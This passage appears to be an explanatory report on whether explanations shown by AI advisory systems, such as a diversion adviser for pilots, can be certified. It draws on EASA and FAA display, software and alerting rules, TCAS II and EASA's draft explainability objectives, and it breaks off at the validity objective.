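# Assurance and certification of the explanations that AI advisory systems show to operators

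## What is an explanation to an operator, and what would it mean to certify one?

An advisory system is software that recommends a decision or action and leaves the choice to a person. Such systems can suggest alternate airports to pilots, landing sequences to air traffic controllers, diagnoses to clinicians and corrective actions to control room staff. Many use machine learning, in which developers fit a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Designers often add an explanation to the display, which is information about why the system gave a particular output. The operator is the person who reads the explanation and acts on it, such as the pilot or clinician, not the airline or hospital.

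Regulators already certify the equipment that produces the other safety-related information on an airliner's displays. Certification is a competent body's formal finding that a product meets the rules that apply to it, and assurance is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence in it. Whether explanations can go through the same process is an open question, and the rules are still in draft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, had yet to respond to the public comments on them in September 2026.

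### A diversion on the screen

Suppose an airliner is half an hour from its destination and rain is crossing the airfield. A tablet beside the crew shows a recommendation to divert to another airport. Below that, it shows the reason (the destination runway is wet and the crosswind is strong), followed by the latest weather report and the runway data. A percentage in the corner shows the system's confidence. The display also has a space, currently blank, for a warning that conditions are outside those the system was designed for.

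Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, built a prototype of this kind and tested it with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. It recommended up to three airports and coloured a table cell yellow where an airport barely met a criterion and red where it missed one. A more recent system, FOR-DEC AI from Kairós Aeroespacial, was among ten finalists in a competition that EASA held in September 2026. AVweb reported that the company intends the flight crew to be able to trace the system's reasoning.

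Of the five items on the imagined tablet, only the stated reason is plainly an explanation. The recommendation is what needs explaining. The weather report and runway data describe the airfield and would be the same on a tablet with no AI. They become part of an explanation only if the display marks them as the inputs the system used. The confidence figure bears on how far to rely on the output, but a high percentage is not a reason to divert, and a model can be wrong with high confidence. The warning may be the most useful item on the screen when it lights up, but it concerns the system's limits and does not explain why the system recommended a diversion.

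Whether displayed information counts as an explanation depends on what the designers attach it to, not on how it looks. In one version of the prototype that Zhang and colleagues tested, coloured cells explained the system's recommendations. Another version gave no recommendations and used the same colours during normal flight as hints about the surrounding airports, such as a wet runway. If an engine failed, it might highlight a crosswind of 16 knots that had not mattered before. A red crosswind cell was therefore an explanation in the first version and a plain alert in the second. Anyone applying to certify such a display would have to declare which it was, because both must be right about the wind, but an explanation also needs evidence that it is right about the system.

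### Who the explanation is for

A pilot with minutes to choose, an engineer improving the model and an investigator working through recorded data after an accident may all ask why the system recommended a diversion, but they need different answers. EASA's March 2024 concept paper, which gives guidance for early machine learning applications, separates information that makes a model interpretable from understandable information for the end user on how the system came to its results. EASA calls the latter operational explainability. A proposed successor, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, extends the guidance to more techniques and to advanced automation.

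Developers look for causal relationships between inputs and outputs, the boundaries of the model and unwanted bias in the data. With the diversion adviser, they would want to know how much the state of the runway affects the output across thousands of flights. An investigator has one flight to explain and months to do it, and would find it useful to have a record of which weather report the system had received, what it computed and what the crew saw. Neither explanation would fit on the tablet or help the crew much.

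*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction by classifying explanations by scope and timing. A local explanation concerns a single output, while a global one concerns the model as a whole. Either may come before, with or after the output. Someone deciding whether to act on a particular recommendation needs a local explanation when the recommendation appears. A global explanation can inform a pilot's general confidence during training, but it cannot settle what to do about a specific runway on a given night.

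Much of the field's thinking started from the developer's side. The assurance guidance in the University of York's *Explainability* gives four reasons for explaining a decision: to justify it in an assurance or regulatory process, to correct errors in training, to improve performance and to discover what influences learning. Helping a pilot make a decision is not one of them. This matters when someone proposes using a laboratory method in the cockpit, because the technical methods are often approximations, as McDermid and colleagues point out. An engineer can tolerate an approximation because they can rerun the analysis and compare it with others, whereas a pilot sees only one explanation, once.

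### What certification involves

Regulators certify a wind sensor rather than its individual readings, on evidence that the readings will be good enough in the conditions where people will use the sensor. Certifying an explanation would likewise mean certifying the function that generates explanations, before any crew has read one.

Certification starts from the intended function, a statement of what the equipment is for. The tablet as a whole is meant to help a crew choose an airport. The explanation needs its own intended function. As EASA sees it, the recipient should be able to use the explanation to assess whether the decision is appropriate. This is demanding, because an explanation could be clear, prompt and accurate and still not make that assessment possible.

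*System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on airliner systems from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines terms for the ways a function can go wrong. A failure is an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended. An error is a mistake made by crew or maintenance staff, or during development. A failure condition is a condition, caused by failures or errors, that affects the aeroplane or people, taking into account the phase of flight and any adverse circumstances. The circular grades failure conditions by severity and sets an acceptable probability for each grade.

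| Severity | Typical effect | Acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Around 1 in 1,000 or less (for reference; no calculation required) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, significantly more work | Around 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a crew too overloaded to perform its tasks reliably | Around 1 in 10 million or less |
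| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Around 1 in a billion or less |

The severity of a wrong explanation depends on the situation. If the runway is in fact dry and the crew divert unnecessarily, the effect may be small, since the FAA gives a routine change of flight plan as an example of a minor effect. With an engine out and little fuel left, the same diversion reduces safety margins and belongs in a more severe category. The opposite mistake looks worse, because a display that recommends continuing on the false grounds that the runway is dry and the wind light could lead a crew to land on a runway they would otherwise have avoided.

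Severity then sets the assurance level, which is the rigour the regulator requires of development. Engineers cannot test every state of a complex system, so part of the confidence in it has to come from how they built it. This reasoning fits explanations closely, because when a display shows a wrong reason, often no part has broken and the cause is a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation. Such mistakes do not occur at a steady rate per flight hour, so the probabilities in the table are of limited help against them.

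Developers validate requirements by showing that they are the right ones for the intended use, and verify a product by showing that it meets those requirements. For example, a display might be required to name the two inputs that most influenced the recommendation. The display could pass every test of that requirement, and the requirement could still fail validation because the crew needed to know about a third input, such as fuel.

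Traceability is the set of documented links from a hazard to a requirement, from the requirement to its implementation, and from there to the evidence that the product meets the requirement. Certification requires these links for every function, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes, but machine learning makes them harder to establish. If a model recommends a diversion because of a wet runway and a strong crosswind, it learned that relation in training rather than from a rule a programmer wrote, so the reason on the screen can't be traced to a line of code. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that requirements passed down from level to level, as in conventional development, may not fully describe how such a system behaves.

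A means of compliance is a method the regulator accepts for showing that a product meets a rule. The FAA circular is one, and it allows applicants to propose others. A developer may also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

One provision in the FAA circular is directly relevant to explanations. When a safety analysis relies on the crew to notice and respond to something, the applicant has to verify that the indication appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act on it successfully and in time. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. If the indication is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew will take the required action.

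An applicant might argue that bad diversion advice is a minor matter because pilots will read the reason and see that it does not hold. This argument takes safety credit for the pilots' check, meaning that it counts the check as a protection. The explanation is then part of that protection. If it looks convincing when the advice is wrong, the protection fails in the cases where the safety analysis relies on it.

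### Three questions in one "because"

"Divert, because the runway is wet and the crosswind is strong" contains three claims: that diverting is the right advice, that the runway is wet and the crosswind strong, and that those facts produced the recommendation. A busy reader will accept or reject all three together, but confirming one does not establish the other two.

Zhang and colleagues built a scenario in which sound reasons lead to poor advice. A power cut closes Hamburg about an hour before a flight from Egypt is due to land there, and the prototype recommends Hanover, the usual alternate. Everything the display shows about Hanover can be true, and the prototype does rank airports on the criteria in its table. But it doesn't account for traffic, and every other aircraft bound for Hamburg also needs an alternate. Hanover ran full in the real event behind the scenario. Four pilots who discussed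 the scenario beforehand raised the traffic problem without prompting. The same can happen with the imagined tablet. The runway may be wet and the wind strong, and the system may have acted on both, while the alternate it recommends is filling up. A list of the factors a system weighed doesn't show whether it left out an important one.

In a variation of the story, the weather report is forty minutes old and the runway has since dried. The system took "wet" as an input and acted on it, so the explanation accurately gives the system's reason, but that reason is false. Diverting might still be right, if a thunderstorm not yet in the data is approaching the airfield, but only by luck.

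In another version, the rain is real, the wind is strong and diverting is sensible, but the deciding factor for the model was the time of day, because flights in its training data diverted from this airport more often in the evening. A separate routine then chose the weather as the reason to display, and everything the crew can check agrees with the screen. On a dry, calm evening, the same model may recommend diverting again and display another plausible reason, and the crew's good experience with the system will lead them to believe it.

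A milder form of this can occur without machine learning. Zhang and colleagues' prototype scores each airport by a weighted sum of criteria, with hand-tuned weights, but its colours mark each criterion separately. A red crosswind cell shows that an airport misses the crosswind criterion, but not how much that miss counted in the total. The researchers observe that, with so many criteria, it is hard to work out exactly what caused a recommendation.

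Researchers call the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually determined the output its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, and an explanation can be very plausible without being faithful at all. For example, bad weather is a plausible reason for almost any diversion, whether or not it determined the system's advice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) includes faithfulness among its four principles for explainable AI, under the name "explanation accuracy". A summary of NIST's earlier draft in PogoWasRight's *AI Standards Update* distinguishes explanation accuracy, which concerns how the system reached its conclusion, from decision accuracy, which concerns whether the conclusion was correct.

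McDermid and colleagues note that explanation methods describe how a model arrived at an output, whereas people also use explanations to give good reasons for an action. The word "because" makes the two easy to confuse. A pilot who reads that the runway is wet will probably take it as a reason to divert, but the method can show at most that the wetness influenced the model's output. McDermid and colleagues also warn that presenting such interpretations as more rigorous or complete than they are contributes to unjustified trust.

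The crew can answer some of the three questions more easily than others. They can read the wind themselves and ask the tower about the runway. They can also judge the advice, but Zhang and colleagues found that most diversion decisions have no inherent right or wrong answer. The researchers therefore asked pilots how they would decide. For a passenger having a heart attack over the sea, the prototype recommended Casablanca, while the pilots preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife.

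Faithfulness is much harder to check from the cockpit, because it requires varying the inputs and observing how the output changes. The prototype did let pilots edit its criteria, and a few did so to see how the recommendations changed. Those who got it to recommend the airport they already favoured took this as confirmation. A proper test needs many more cases than a crew can try in flight, so it has to be done before the system enters service.

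## How do existing aviation rules make displayed information trustworthy?

Pilots can act on an airspeed reading without knowing anything about the software that displays it because the manufacturer has to produce two kinds of evidence before the airliner enters service. Evidence of integrity shows that the displayed value is right, or that the crew will find out when it isn't, and evidence of usability shows that a trained crew can read the value, understand it and act on it in time. In Europe, the requirements for both are in CS-25, the certification specifications for large aeroplanes, and many of them come with an "acceptable means of compliance" (AMC). US rules use the same numbers for the corresponding sections.

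### Blank screens and wrong ones

EASA's CS 25.1309 is the general safety requirement for aeroplane systems. It uses the same severity scale and probabilities as the FAA circular on system design. EASA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and an applicant can't normally satisfy this by calculating that the failure is improbable.

The best-known number in the scheme, one in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic condition, has a modest origin. Accident records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and aeroplane systems accounted for roughly a tenth of those. Regulators did not want new designs to do worse, so they set a ceiling of one in ten million for all systems together. They then assumed that an aeroplane has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and shared the allowance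 equally among them:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

EASA calls the figure of one hundred arbitrary. Engineers can still use the target, because they can combine the failure rates of sensors, computers and power supplies and compare the result with it.

More specific guidance for electronic displays appears in EASA's AMC 25-11 and its American counterpart, the FAA's *AC 25-11B* (2014), which share much of their wording. Displays can lose information or show it wrongly, and EASA distinguishes two kinds of wrong information. In the first, the system flags the error or the crew would easily notice it. In the second, which EASA calls misleading, the error is hard or impossible to detect and the crew assume that the value is correct. Minutes of a committee that advised the FAA on the guidance mention an extensive discussion of how to define "misleading information", including some controversial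 issues.

The FAA gives example classifications for common displays. The probabilities in the table are the ones that 25.1309 attaches to each class.

| Failure condition | Classification | Acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No attitude on any display, including the standby | Catastrophic | Around 1 in a billion or less |
| No attitude on any primary display | Major to hazardous | Around 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, or less |
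| Misleading attitude on both primary displays | Catastrophic | Around 1 in a billion or less |
| Misleading attitude on one primary display | Hazardous | Around 1 in 10 million or less |
| No airspeed on any display, including the standby | Catastrophic | Around 1 in a billion or less |
| Misleading airspeed on both primary displays, with stall or overspeed warning also lost | Catastrophic | Around 1 in a billion or less |
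| No vertical speed on any display, or misleading vertical speed to both pilots | Major | Around 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Misleading weather radar picture (display part only) | Major | Around 1 in 100,000 or less |

Attitude is the aeroplane's pitch and roll, which pilots cannot reliably feel in cloud. Losing both primary attitude displays may be only a major failure condition, because the crew know what they have lost and can turn to the standby instrument. A false attitude on both displays is catastrophic, because nothing may prompt the crew to look elsewhere. A false attitude on one display is classed as hazardous as long as the other displays contradict it. If the standby has also failed, the FAA raises the class to catastrophic because the crew may be unable to identify the correct display.

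For engine instruments too, the FAA treats misleading information as more serious than missing information. It classes the loss of required indications for more than one engine as hazardous and a misleading display of them as catastrophic. A thrust reading that is too high during take-off can directly cause a runway overrun or a collision with an obstacle. EASA's probability limit for a misleading display ranges from one in ten million to one in a billion, so the two regulators do not always classify the same condition the same way.

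EASA also generally treats an attitude display error of more than 5 degrees in pitch or 10 degrees in roll as dangerous. An engineer can therefore tilt a sensor through a known angle, read the display and determine whether the error is acceptable.

These rules apply to equipment that the manufacturer installs. EASA excludes handheld and laptop devices from AMC 25-11, so it would not cover the tablet with the diversion advice unless someone built the tablet into the flight deck. European operating rules instead restrict portable tablets to applications whose failure would have minor effects at worst. A diversion adviser whose bad advice could have worse effects would need to be certified as part of the aeroplane.

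### How severity sets the rigour of software

Software mistakes have no steady failure rate, so regulators rely on rigorous development instead. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, and the level that applies depends on the worst failure condition the software could contribute to.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives to meet | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
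|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision must independently change the outcome |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

The higher levels also require more checks by someone other than the developer. Meeting the objectives does not establish a failure probability for the software, and DO-178C does not claim that it does.

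Software that could put a false attitude on both primary displays is Level A. Software that draws only the weather radar picture could be Level C if the designers can keep it from interfering with anything more critical. On a shared screen, the FAA wants the program that decides what appears in each window to be developed to the level of the most critical window it manages. EASA allows some relaxation of these levels based on system architecture, for example where the failure condition could occur only if two independently developed functions both contained errors.

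### One airspeed reading, from sensor to screen

Aeroplanes measure airspeed by comparing two air pressures. A forward-facing tube called a pitot probe senses the pressure of the oncoming air, and small openings elsewhere on the aeroplane sense the static pressure of the surrounding air. An air data computer calculates the speed from the difference and sends it down a data bus with a label identifying the quantity and a status code indicating whether it is valid. A display computer reads the message, checks it and draws the number beside a moving scale.

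The FAA recommends range, staleness and validity checks on the inputs to safety-critical displays wherever possible. An airspeed of 900 knots on an airliner fails the range check. A reading of 250 knots looks normal but fails the staleness check if it stopped updating several seconds ago. The system can also compare the captain's airspeed with the first officer's, which comes from a different probe and computer. When a check detects an error, the display has to keep the crew from using the value, for instance by removing it or putting an X through it. The FAA adds that a different processor from the one that produced the bad value should flag or remove it, since a single fault could otherwise produce a bad value and keep the system from catching it.

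Comparing sources helps only if they fail independently. In 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes on Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the measured airspeeds became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, the crew lost control and all 228 people on board died. Safety analysts therefore have to look for causes that could make several sources fail together, as well as for individual failures.

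Aviation rules also rely on traceability, which links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Suppose the analysts identify a hazard in which both pilots see a false airspeed and the stall warning has failed. They might require the display to compare the two airspeed sources and alert the crew when they differ by a stated number of knots for a stated time. Software engineers turn this into detailed requirements and then code, and testers feed in two diverging speeds to see whether the alert appears. Under DO-178C the links run in both directions, so an auditor can trace a requirement to its test result or a line of code back to its requirement. Code with no requirement behind it is a problem even if it has never caused a failure, because nobody has assessed what it might do.

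The approach has an impressive record in verification, which checks that a system meets its requirements. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification. It attributes all modern aircraft failures to faulty requirements validation, which may involve mistakes in the hazard analysis or in assumptions about the environment. Its example is the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes involving MCAS, a flight control function that could push the nose down. The developers had not dealt adequately with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor. An explanation could fail in the same way if developers correctly implemented a requirement to show the wrong thing.

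Some displayed values come from databases rather than sensors. The runway length on a diversion display, for example, comes from a database that airlines typically update every 28 days. Several organisations may have handled the figure since a surveyor measured it. DO-200B, RTCA's 2015 standard for processing aeronautical data, requires each organisation to define the quality the data need, including accuracy, resolution, completeness and timeliness. Each must also protect the data against corruption, commonly with checksums, and keep records for tracing an item back to its origin. The standard has three assurance levels, based on how severe the effects of corrupted data could be. Following it gives good grounds for believing that the runway length on the screen is the one the supplier received. It can't correct a bad survey, and it doesn't cover the conclusions an advisory system produces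 from the number.

### Showing that pilots can use the information

Most of the evidence described so far would not reveal that a correct airspeed was displayed in an unreadable typeface. CS 25.1302, which EASA added to its rules in 2007, covers whether the crew can use the equipment. Manufacturers must show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can safely perform its intended tasks. The crew must have the controls and information those tasks need, and EASA later corrected the wording to make it clearer that both are necessary. The information must be clear, precise enough for the task and accessible in the time available. Where safe operation depends on it, pilots must also be able to see the effects of their own actions. The equipment must behave predictably, let pilots intervene and help them manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make.

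EASA explains that information is "clear and unambiguous" when the crew can perceive it correctly, understand it in the context of their task and use it to carry out the intended action. Paragraph 25.1309 covers whether the information is true.

EASA comes close to asking for explanations in one passage, which interprets the requirement for predictable behaviour to mean that a qualified crew "can know what the system is doing and why". The crew must know enough about how the system will respond to their actions or a changing situation to operate it safely. EASA distinguishes this behaviour from the system's internal logic, much of which the crew do not need to know. A pilot's knowledge of how an autopilot mode works can therefore satisfy the "why", even if the screen shows no reason. For automated systems, EASA recommends that displays show what the system is doing, what it is trying to do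 and what it will do next, but the recommendation does not mention why.

The applicant begins by describing the intended function in enough detail for the regulator to judge it. EASA considers "enhance situation awareness" too vague. It wants to know which assessments, decisions and actions the crew will base on the information, and what other information they will need with it. EASA would presumably also find "to increase trust" too vague as the intended function of an explanation.

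For a familiar display, comparison with an already approved one may be enough evidence, while drawings and calculations can settle questions such as whether both pilots can see an instrument. EASA expects closer scrutiny as a design becomes more novel, complex or integrated. For a novel way of managing what appears on the displays, it does not accept analysis alone and asks for simulations of typical flights. It also wants tests of whether crews can tell new symbols apart, understand them and remember them.

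EASA distinguishes evaluations from tests. An applicant can run an evaluation on anything from a cardboard-like mock-up to a real aeroplane, often before the design is final and generally without the regulator present. A test uses equipment that conforms to the design under approval, and the regulator observes it. Both should expose pilots to abnormal conditions as well as routine ones. If the pilots make no errors, the scenarios may have been too easy. EASA does not consider it feasible to set a limit on how often errors may occur, so these exercises mainly reveal weaknesses that designers can fix.

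European air traffic management rules have no close equivalent of CS 25.1302 for controllers' equipment. Service providers must assess the safety of changes to their "functional system", which covers people, procedures and equipment. That assessment can include usability, but the rules specify in less detail than CS 25.1302 what a controller must be able to understand from a display. An AI adviser that proposes landing sequences to controllers would therefore face less detailed human factors requirements than one in the cockpit.

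### What an alert has to tell the crew

Section 25.1322 governs flight crew alerts, the information that has to interrupt the crew, and the FAA (2022) sets out three grades. A warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response. A caution also requires immediate awareness, but the crew can respond later. An advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. Alerts must be easy to detect and understand in all foreseeable conditions, including when several go off together, and must let the crew identify what is wrong and determine what to do, if anything. They must also disappear when the condition that triggered them ends.

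Applicants typically show compliance by describing each alert, as the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) explains in its human factors guidance. Depending on the system, they may add laboratory, simulator or flight evaluations. The regulator may also ask them to demonstrate any likely combination of simultaneous alerts.

Flight-deck alerts use red for warnings and amber or yellow for cautions. The European alerting rule, which follows EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*, limits other uses of those colours on the flight deck so that they do not weaken alerts. If Zhang and colleagues' diversion prototype became an installed display, its red and yellow cells would need a justification or different colours.

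A fire warning gives a reason for action, and that reason is close to faithful by construction. The detector that senses the fire triggers an alert that names it, without a separate program generating a plausible explanation. EASA requires applicants to verify that sensors and logic trigger such indications correctly across causes, flight phases and operating conditions.

### TCAS II, an adviser that hardly explains itself

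TCAS II, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, is certified to give advice that pilots follow within seconds. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and estimates the time to closest approach. Roughly 20 to 48 seconds before that point, depending on altitude, it issues a traffic advisory, "Traffic, traffic". If the threat persists, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb", at about 15 to 35 seconds. A display marks the vertical speeds to fly in green and those to avoid in red. When both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate their advice so that they do not direct the aircraft toward each other.

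A crew who receive a TCAS II resolution advisory to climb learn almost nothing about why climbing is better than descending. The system is designed for crews to begin responding within about five seconds, which leaves no time to weigh an argument. International procedures tell them to follow the advisory even if a controller has instructed otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aeroplane. The 2002 collision over Überlingen showed the danger of ambiguity on this point. The crew of a Tupolev received a TCAS II advisory to climb and a controller's instruction to descend. They descended, while the crew of a Boeing also descended in line with their own advisory, and 71 people died. EASA now asks applicants to describe what the crew should conclude and do when displayed information conflicts with other information on the flight deck.

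The most important substitute for an explanation is the published logic, which RTCA includes in the performance standard for the equipment. The software projects both aircraft's paths, simulates a climb and a descent with an assumed pilot delay, and compares the vertical separation each would achieve. It selects a manoeuvre that doesn't cross the other aircraft's altitude if that gives enough separation. It then selects the strength that changes the flight path least while still keeping the aircraft far enough apart. Every "Climb" therefore has a definite reason, which the pilots never see but an investigator can work out from the recorded data. Engineers can also test the same rules in vast numbers of simulated encounters before anyone flies with them.

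Aviation also relies on training. Pilots practise resolution advisories in simulators and learn what each command means, so they do not need the meaning explained in flight. EASA warns against relying on training too heavily, having found that it was often inappropriate to accept an error-prone design because training would compensate. For example, an earlier version of TCAS II used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell crews to reduce their rate of climb or descent, and some crews increased it. The advice was sensible, but some pilots misunderstood the wording, and only monitoring of real flights fully revealed the problem. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off".

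The traffic display gives pilots more evidence for the facts behind the advice than for the choice of advice. It shows the threatening aircraft as a red square with its relative altitude, and an arrow if it is climbing or descending, so pilots can see that there is something to avoid. It doesn't show how the system compared their options of climbing and descending, and the bearing is too imprecise for them to plan a manoeuvre from the display alone.

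Giving commands without explaining them, as TCAS II does, suits a narrow problem with few inputs, fixed logic and little time, where the safest policy is nearly always to comply. The safety argument relies little on pilots spotting a bad command. A diversion adviser differs because the crew have minutes to decide, must weigh many factors and are expected to catch poor advice. Without an explanation, they would lack the information they need to do that, which would be acceptable only if the advice were reliable enough to need no check.

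Publishing the logic also helps less when nobody wrote it by hand. The newer ACAS X family selects its advice using large numerical tables, which a computer optimised against a probabilistic model of encounters. Engineers can inspect the tables and reproduce the advice exactly. But the tables contain numerical penalties for the available actions, and these are further than hand-written rules from the reasons a pilot would recognise.

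### Where a stated reason falls outside the rules

Much of this also applies to AI advice. If the diversion display reports a wet runway and a strong crosswind, a manufacturer can trace both facts to their sources and check that they are current. A staleness check would catch the forty-minute-old weather report, and DO-200B would cover the runway data. Conventional software can draw the text, and it can be developed to whatever assurance level is required for the hazard.

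The nearest existing category for the recommendation itself is a misleading display of crew procedures, which the FAA classes as anywhere from major to catastrophic, depending on the procedure and the situation. But specialists write and approve each step of an electronic checklist beforehand, so a tester can compare the screen with the approved text. When an AI adviser composes a recommendation for the current weather, the tester has no approved text to compare it with.

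The word "because" is even harder to assess, as none of these requirements specifically covers whether a displayed reason is the one that produced the advice. A regulator could try to treat a false reason as misleading information, since the crew would have trouble detecting it and would probably assume it was correct. That seems a fair reading of the category, but it gives the tester no reference for measuring the error. An error in displayed attitude can be measured in degrees from the true attitude. If the crosswind influenced the model slightly more than the wet runway did, and the display names only the runway, no rule determines whether the error is dangerous, tolerable or an error at all.

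For ordinary software, DO-178C comes close to supplying evidence that a displayed reason affected the advice. At Level A, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, so they would know whether "runway wet" mattered in a hand-written rule. A neural network's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions, with few decisions to test. Testers could cover all of it and learn almost nothing about which inputs drive the advice, because that depends on the learned numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that verification relies largely on understanding how an implementation works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. A display could therefore meet the existing requirements and still give "wet runway" as the reason when the model had based its advice on the time of day.

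## What do aviation regulators ask of an AI system's explanations?

In draft guidance, EASA goes beyond the rules for existing displays and asks for explanations to be valid, but it covers validity in a single sentence. EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021 and extended it in March 2024 with Issue 02 of its concept paper, a 283-page document of numbered objectives and commentary. Ten of the objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19, concern operational explainability, which covers explanations meant for the operator.

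EASA describes the concept paper as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. The paper is not a regulation, but EASA can apply its objectives to an individual project through a Certification Review Item, which sets out what EASA expects of that applicant. For many objectives, the paper gives an "anticipated" means of compliance. Where it gives none, the objective still applies, but the applicant has to devise a method and persuade EASA that it is good enough.

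### Advice that needs an explanation and information that does not

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how they divide tasks and authority between person and machine. A Level 1A system adds to what the operator can perceive or work out, and EASA does not expect it to change how the operator works. EASA's examples are a flight deck system that detects nearby traffic and a controller's conflict probe that uses AI to analyse climb profiles. A Level 1B system helps the operator make decisions, for example by proposing the best diversion or a better order for arriving aircraft. A Level 2 system makes decisions or takes actions itself under human oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no human involvement.

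EASA sees no need for new guidance on explanations for Level 1A systems. Crews will use these systems as they use today's equipment, so the existing requirements for interface design, such as CS 25.1302, are enough. With a Level 1B system, the operator must make a judgement, or at least agree with a solution method. EASA concludes that the operator needs an explanation to use the output, and that developers need new guidance on how to provide one.

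This boundary depends on the operator's task, not on how hard the model is to understand. A neural network that detects traffic may be as opaque as one that chooses airports, but it outputs only an aircraft's position, with no reasons that could be wrong. A crew can often check that position through the window, and engineers can check it against radar. In Zhang and colleagues' diversion prototype, the version with coloured hints about surrounding airports would probably be Level 1A, and the version with recommendations Level 1B. That split is a little uncomfortable, since a highlighted crosswind can steer a crew away from an airport almost as effectively as a recommendation can. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid the explanation objectives would have a reason to describe its advice as a hint.

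EASA's general reason for wanting explanations is that as systems take on more authority, operators will be less aware of the logic behind what the systems do, which could make the interaction less efficient and reduce trust. Rejecting bad advice comes up only in one of the objectives, EXP-12, and not in this general reason.

### What the operator should see, and when

The table condenses the ten objectives and shows which of them have an anticipated means of compliance.

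| Objective | What the applicant should do | Anticipated means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Characterise the need for an explanation of each output that matters to the operator's tasks | None |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations in a clear and unambiguous form | Yes |
| EXP-12 | Define relevant explanations, which the operator can use to assess whether the decision is appropriate | Yes |
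| EXP-13 | Choose a level of detail that suits the task, the situation, the operator's expertise and the general trust in the system | Yes |
| EXP-14 | Let the operator adjust the level of detail, if the system can be customised | Yes |
| EXP-15 | Define when the explanation will be available | Yes, shared with EXP-16 |
| EXP-16 | Let the operator ask for an explanation or for more detail | Yes, shared with EXP-15 |
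| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | None |
| EXP-18 | Include procedures for handling the system's monitoring outputs in training and instructions | None |
| EXP-19 | Inform the operator of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them | None |

EXP-10 is done on paper and determines where the later objectives apply. On the diversion tablet, for example, the recommended airport would need an explanation, but the distance to it would not.

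For EXP-11, EASA largely reuses its guidance on clear and unambiguous flight deck displays. An applicant could show compliance by asking pilots in a simulator what they understood. Such a test would not distinguish a false reason from a true one if both were in plain words.

EXP-12 has the fullest commentary of the ten. EASA suggests six kinds of content for an explanation:

- the goal behind the decision
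- the assumptions and context that the developers used in training the system
- the reasoning in the case at hand, given either as its logic or as the steps and the weight of each factor
- the elements of the situation that the system selected and analysed
- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk
- the sources of the data

EASA illustrates the last item with two pilots who need to know that their weather information came from different sources. The trade-off could matter just as much to a crew. A captain with a sick passenger, for example, would want to know if the airline had tuned the diversion adviser to favour airports where it has its own ground staff.

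Only the reasoning and the selected elements on EASA's list directly concern what determined the output. EASA gives the list as an example of what an explanation might contain, so an applicant could omit the weights and show the goal, the weather and its source. That would help the crew judge the diversion, but they would have very little basis for checking whether the display had given the system's actual reason.

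The six items would not all fit on a tablet, and EXP-13 deals with how much to show. EASA notes that a long explanation takes effort to absorb and may be useless in an emergency, while a terse one may leave the operator without a proper understanding. Experienced operators generally need less detail than novices. EASA also observes that an operator who trusts the system may accept an explanation with fewer details, while one who distrusts it may want more. This is plausible as a description of people, but using it as a design rule would give the least material for spotting bad advice to the operators least inclined to look for it. EASA's September 2026 conference paper warns that people may over-trust or under-trust a system's outputs.

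Under EXP-14, the designer can set a default level of detail, the operator can choose one in advance, or the system can adapt the level to the situation within limits fixed in the design. The last option would require more testing, because a crew might practise with a full explanation but get a shorter one during an engine failure, and the applicant would have to show that both were adequate.

EXP-15 and EXP-16 cover when explanations should be given. EASA counts training as an explanation given before the operation, and calls it latent explainability. A pilot who has learned how a system works can work out why it behaves as it does without reading an explanation. TCAS II depends on this. It works less well for a learned model, which may not behave as pilots were taught it would. During the operation, EASA wants information to come before any action that affects the conduct of the flight.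 For example, if an AI system could lower the undercarriage, the crew should know beforehand, because the aircraft will handle differently. In time-critical situations, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation, and the explanation can follow later. With a Level 1B adviser, the operator makes the decision, so an explanation can inform it only if it comes first.

### A valid explanation, by no stated method

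EASA names five attributes of operational explainability (understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity) and says it will develop all of them in the objectives and the anticipated means of compliance. It does so for the first four. For validity, it gives only a one-sentence objective, EXP-17: for each output relevant to the tasks, the applicant should ensure the validity of the specified explanation.

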